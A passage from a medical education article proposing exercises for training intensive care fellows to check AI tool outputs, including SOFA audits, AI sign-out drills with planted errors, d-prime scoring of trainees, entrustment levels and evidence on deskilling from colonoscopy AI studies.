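Teng and colleagues suggest that trainees audit a tool they already trust, such as the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). It scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4: the lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. Experts agreed on its original cut-offs in the 1990s. An updated version appeared in 2025, so everyone should use the same one.

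The exercise takes about 90 minutes. Pairs of trainees receive the same three anonymised charts and spend half an hour calculating the scores by hand. They then compare their totals with each other's and with the scores in the electronic record, and trace every difference to its source. They spend the last 20 minutes looking up who developed the score, which assumptions it relies on and how well it has performed in different hospitals.

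The charts should include a sedated patient, a patient with no recent bilirubin result and a patient with long-standing kidney disease. If trainees score a deeply sedated patient as they see him, he gets 4 points for the brain, but he may get none if trainees score his state before sedation. A missing bilirubin result often counts as normal. The man with kidney disease in the earlier example, whose creatinine is always about 310 µmol/L, gets 3 points on the original score although his kidneys have not recently worsened.

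These choices also affect machine learning tools, because the Sepsis-3 definition requires a rise of at least 2 SOFA points. How a developer scores sedated patients or missing results can change which patients are labelled septic in the model's training data. Trainees who have just disagreed by 4 points on one patient's score will find it easier to see why these labels matter.

### The AI sign-out drill

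Teng and colleagues propose a drill in which a team checks an AI-written sign-out, the summary that one shift gives the next, against the record. The team links the main claims to source data, looks for omissions, says what is uncertain and decides what would make it stop the handover. Their examples of dangerous faults include a coherent summary that misses a rising need for vasopressors or gives the wrong device settings.

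The instructor needs a simulated record and a summary with a few planted errors. One trainee reads the summary aloud, another looks for each claim in the record, and a third lists what is missing. The following summary describes a woman with pneumonia who is on a ventilator.

| Summary | Record | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| "Stable on noradrenaline" | Dose rose from 0.08 to 0.22 micrograms per kilogram per minute in six hours | Stop the handover and examine her |
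| "PEEP 8" (the pressure kept in the lungs between breaths) | Ventilator set to 12 | Check the ventilator and correct the summary |
| "Pneumonia" | Notes say pneumonia or fluid overload | Restore the uncertainty |
| Nothing about allergies | Severe reaction to an antibiotic last week | Add it |
| "Heparin stopped because platelets fell" | Same | Accept it |

Ten minutes is enough for the check and twenty for the discussion. Repeating the drill with another patient and a four-minute limit shows what the team leaves out when it is busy. Some summaries should contain no errors, because a team that always finds one will learn to keep searching until it finds something to reject.

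### Simulated patients with planted errors

In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education*, Hayes (2026) recommends simulations in which instructors deliberately misconfigure the AI. Learners have to notice the fault, question the output, correct the problem and document their reasons. Hayes proposes this for radiographers, but it is easy to adapt for intensive care physicians. He works for a training company, and he acknowledges that how the simulations affect uncritical acceptance of AI still needs direct study.

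In an ICU version, the trainee assesses a mannequin with a monitor, a chart and a nurse available, as in the Imperial experiment. The screen might show a recommended dose that is right for a 176 kg patient when this patient weighs 80 kg, or show no sepsis alert because the last white cell count is 15 hours old. The nurse should know the case well enough to answer questions but not hint at the error. After about ten minutes, the instructor stops the case and asks the trainee which findings she used, which source she checked and what she would report.

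Short written cases are better than full simulations for measuring how often trainees catch errors, because simulations are too slow and a trainee can judge 40 written outputs in about 80 minutes. A useful set has 28 correct outputs and 12 wrong ones: four obvious errors, four subtle ones and four omissions. Several of the correct outputs should be surprising. Two intensivists should agree beforehand on the answer to every scored case, and cases on which they disagree are better used for discussion.

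For training on LLMs, instructors can copy the exercise that Hayden and colleagues used, in which students ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. The students whose first lists were least accurate gained most from it. A discussion afterwards can show each trainee whether the chatbot improved their answer or made it worse.

### Datathons and a supervised local validation

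A datathon brings clinicians and data scientists together, usually for a few days, to answer a clinical question from a large set of patient records. ESICM's latest critical care datathon is its eighth. A unit lead could learn a lot at one about how models go wrong, especially if the team defines sepsis in two ways, counts how many patients change label, and builds the same simple model with each definition. For most other intensivists, a datathon is too long and too different from checking a tool at the bedside to be a priority.

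A supervised local validation is closer to the job. The fellow writes down what staff should do when an alert fires, chooses a threshold with the unit's physicians, and reads 40 charts from a silent run without seeing the tool's scores. She then completes a two-by-two table, calculates the margins of error with a statistician, counts alerts per shift and tells the unit whether she would adopt the tool. Reading the charts takes about eight hours, at 12 minutes each. Forty charts are far too few to decide whether to adopt the tool, and her supervisor should say so, but her readings can form part of the unit's larger review.

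### A timetable for a fellowship year

The timetable below is for a programme with four fellows. The hours are planning estimates, and a programme should replace them with its own figures after a year.

| Month | Activity | Hours per fellow | Faculty hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline test of 40 outputs; appraisal workshop | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | SOFA audit | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | AI sign-out drill | 1 | 3 |
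| 4–5 | Two simulation sessions with planted errors | 4 | 12 |
| 6–8 | Supervised local validation | 12 | 12 |
| 9 | Simulation and handover without the tools | 2 | 6 |
| 10–12 | Three tests of 40 outputs, with feedback after each | 4.5 | 6 |
| 12 | Decision on how much supervision each fellow needs | 0.5 | 4 |
| | Total | 28 | 49 |

Each fellow spends about three and a half working days on the programme. The local validation takes nearly half of that time, so a programme short of time could reserve it for future unit leads and cut everyone else's total to 16 hours. If only half a day is available, the best use is probably one sign-out drill, one set of 40 outputs with feedback and one simulated case without the tool. Lectures are the easiest part to replace, since fellows can watch them at home.

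Writing cases takes more time than teaching. Four tests of 40 outputs need 160 cases, which would take 80 hours to write at half an hour each. Four hospitals could write 40 cases each and share them, which would also let them compare their fellows' results. They would have to keep the answers private and replace cases as tools change.

Finding people to teach the programme may be harder than finding time for it. Morales-Cevallos, Ma Lam and colleagues (2026) reviewed 29 studies in *Use of artificial intelligence in education and training of radiology* and listed limited faculty expertise, crowded curricula and poor infrastructure among the common barriers. About 86% of the studies reported positive outcomes, but these ranged from engagement to diagnostic performance, so the figure does not show that trainees learned to catch errors.

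*Bridging the Implementation Gap in Medical AI Education* treats training for teachers as foundational. Most clinicians trained before AI and report limited confidence in supervising its use. The paper warns that this training may become perfunctory if teachers have no protected time. A programme could begin by giving its faculty the baseline test. Some will do worse than they expect, and it is better to find this out before they start marking fellows.

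### Scoring one trainee

An assessment has to score false rejections as well as detection, or a trainee could pass by rejecting everything.

Suppose a fellow judges the set of 40 outputs. She rejects 9 of the 12 wrong ones and 7 of the 28 correct ones, so her detection rate is 75% and her false rejection rate is 25%. A discrimination index called d′ ("d-prime") combines the two:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

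Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives 0, 75% gives 0.67 and 25% gives −0.67. Her d′ is therefore 0.67 − (−0.67), or about 1.35 before rounding. A trainee whose two rates are equal has a d′ of zero, however high or low they are. For comparison, the rates in the Imperial simulation, 83% and 29%, would give about 1.5, although those errors were extreme. (A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z, so examiners usually adjust it slightly, for example by counting 12 out of 12 as 11.5.)

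The index does not show whether a trainee is too suspicious or too trusting, so feedback should include both rates as well.

| Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | d′ | What to practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 12 (75%) | 7 of 28 (25%) | 1.35 | Both, starting with the errors she missed |
| 11 of 12 (92%) | 14 of 28 (50%) | 1.38 | Accepting correct outputs that surprise |
| 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 of 28 (7%) | 1.25 | Looking for errors and omissions |

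These three fellows are about equally good at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, but they would behave very differently on the unit. If the tool is nearly always right, the fellow who rejects half of its correct outputs may do more harm than the one who misses more errors. But if the errors are dangerous doses, the fellow who misses 7 of 12 is more worrying.

One session contains too few errors to certify a fellow. If a fellow catches 9 out of 12, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from roughly 43% to 95%, and the interval for d′ runs from about 0.4 to 2.3. With a pass mark of 9, a fellow whose true detection rate was 50% would pass about one time in 14, and one whose true rate was 75% would fail about one time in three.

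Three sessions with the same rates would narrow the interval for detection to about 58% to 88%, which is still wide but enough to identify someone who needs more help. The sessions should be only weeks apart, because a fellow's result from the start of the year doesn't reflect the months of practice since then. Each session should also use new cases so that fellows can't rely on memory.

Examiners should assess trainees' reasons as well as their total scores. Hayes wants practical examinations to assess how clearly trainees explain their reasoning and document their use of AI. A fellow who rejects a wrong dose only because they distrust the software may have been lucky, while one who finds that the patient's recorded weight has doubled can make the same check for the next patient. Examiners should also record what the fellow did after rejecting an output, since rejecting it helps only if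 the fellow replaces it with something better. They should discuss any missed error that could have killed a patient, whatever the overall score.

### Deciding when to trust a trainee

A fellow who does well in tests may still not check outputs on a night shift. Medical educators increasingly use entrustable professional activities (EPAs), which are defined clinical tasks that a supervisor lets a trainee do with less and less supervision. ESICM's *From competence to entrustment* (2026) describes a project to develop EPAs for European intensive care, alongside the society's existing list of competencies and its diploma examination. The society plans to pilot the EPAs and expects that supervisors will need training to make consistent decisions across countries.

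An entrustable professional activity (EPA) for this work could be "act on a sepsis tool's output in an adult ICU patient". It should name the tool and the setting, because a trainee who can be trusted in one situation cannot automatically be trusted in another. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* makes this point about students taking patient histories. A fellow may handle sepsis alerts well but accept LLM summaries too readily.

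| Supervision | What the fellow does | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Watches a senior physician check outputs | Can assess sepsis without the tool |
| Direct | Checks outputs with a supervisor present | Several good checks, including some disagreements with the tool |
| Indirect | Checks alone; a supervisor reviews some decisions the same day | Observations by at least three supervisors, plus three test sessions |
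| Independent | Checks alone | Yearly retest, and again after a major change to the tool |

During indirect supervision, the supervisor should review outputs that the fellow accepted as well as those she rejected. Otherwise, nobody will notice the errors she missed.

Supervisors can observe how fellows handle common errors at the bedside, but rare errors need a test. Most sepsis alerts are false, so a supervisor will soon see how a fellow handles a false one. Dangerous dose recommendations should be rare, and a fellow might finish the year without meeting any, so only a test with a planted error can show what she would do. Observation is better than a test for seeing whether she examines the patient, reads the time stamps and calls for help. Ten observations of ten minutes each would take less than two hours of supervisors' time per fellow.

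Character matters too. *AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, written for medical physics residencies, includes honesty about results and mistakes, and knowing when to seek help, in the decision to trust a trainee. In the ICU, supervisors should ask whether the fellow would tell them if she had followed a wrong output. She is more likely to do so if they treat the admission as useful information rather than a failed test. *Report 437* also notes that the supervisor's own character and the pace of work affect these judgements, which is a good reason to use several supervisors and to watch the fellow on both busy and quiet shifts.

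### Keeping the skills to work without the tool

A fellow who can assess a patient alone in her first year may find it harder after five years of using a good AI tool. Most of the debate about this loss of skill, or deskilling, concerns a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) describes in detail in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find polyps. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with 648 done without AI in the three months after, when the same physicians were using AI for some of their other patients.

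The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. The researchers did not randomise patients to the two periods, so the groups may have differed in ways they could not adjust for. The second group contained more men, who have adenomas more often, but this would tend to hide a fall. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long the endoscopists inspected the bowel, which could have had a large effect on the results.

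Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs confirmation, and Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating. A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find a lasting loss of skill. In that trial, 13 Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed.

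| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The figures are the percentage of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm. AI helped the inexperienced group while they had access to it. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. Six of the 13 endoscopists did worse in the last phase, five did better and two stayed about the same.

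Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why the two studies disagree. The Polish physicians worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian trial measured performance after physicians had stopped using AI entirely. Any loss in performance may therefore be temporary. That would be only partly reassuring for an ICU, where a tool is most likely to fail while staff are still using it every day.

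The Norwegian results also don't rule out some loss. For the experienced group, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The inexperienced endoscopists were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a decline. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

It is uncertain how far either study applies to intensive care. Doctors find polyps through continuous visual search, but they recognise septic shock from examination, laboratory results and changes over hours. The closest ICU equivalents may be watching monitors and adjusting ventilators, which are repetitive tasks that software can take over completely.

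van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter whose authors include intensive care researchers in Rotterdam, distinguish automation bias from a slower change, in which physicians practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and spend their attention elsewhere. The letter argues that this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that staff need when the tool is missing or misleading. It recommends regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

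Switching off a useful tool deprives real patients of its benefit. Simulation avoids this, and a unit can also delay the tool's output until the physician has recorded her own assessment. She then practises on every patient, and the output is delayed by no more than a minute or two. The evidence that this order improves decisions is mixed, but the recorded assessments would show over time whether unaided judgement was getting worse. Physicians might take less care over these assessments because they know the tool's answer is coming, so an occasional test without any AI would still be necessary.

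A single ICU could easily miss a gradual decline. Detecting a fall as large as the Polish one would take about 820 patients in each period, and the example unit sees about 100 patients with sepsis a year. Units would therefore have to pool their results or use the same simulated cases every year. They could sensibly begin with skills staff would need within minutes of a failure, such as setting a ventilator by hand, calculating an infusion and giving a handover from the original record.

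Trainees may never learn a skill if the tool always does the task for them. *AI In Dental Education* recommends that trainees show they are competent without AI before supervisors entrust them with AI-related tasks, and that some later assessments also exclude AI. In an ICU, a fellow could adjust ventilators by hand under supervision until she can explain each change, and only then take responsibility for a ventilator that adjusts itself.
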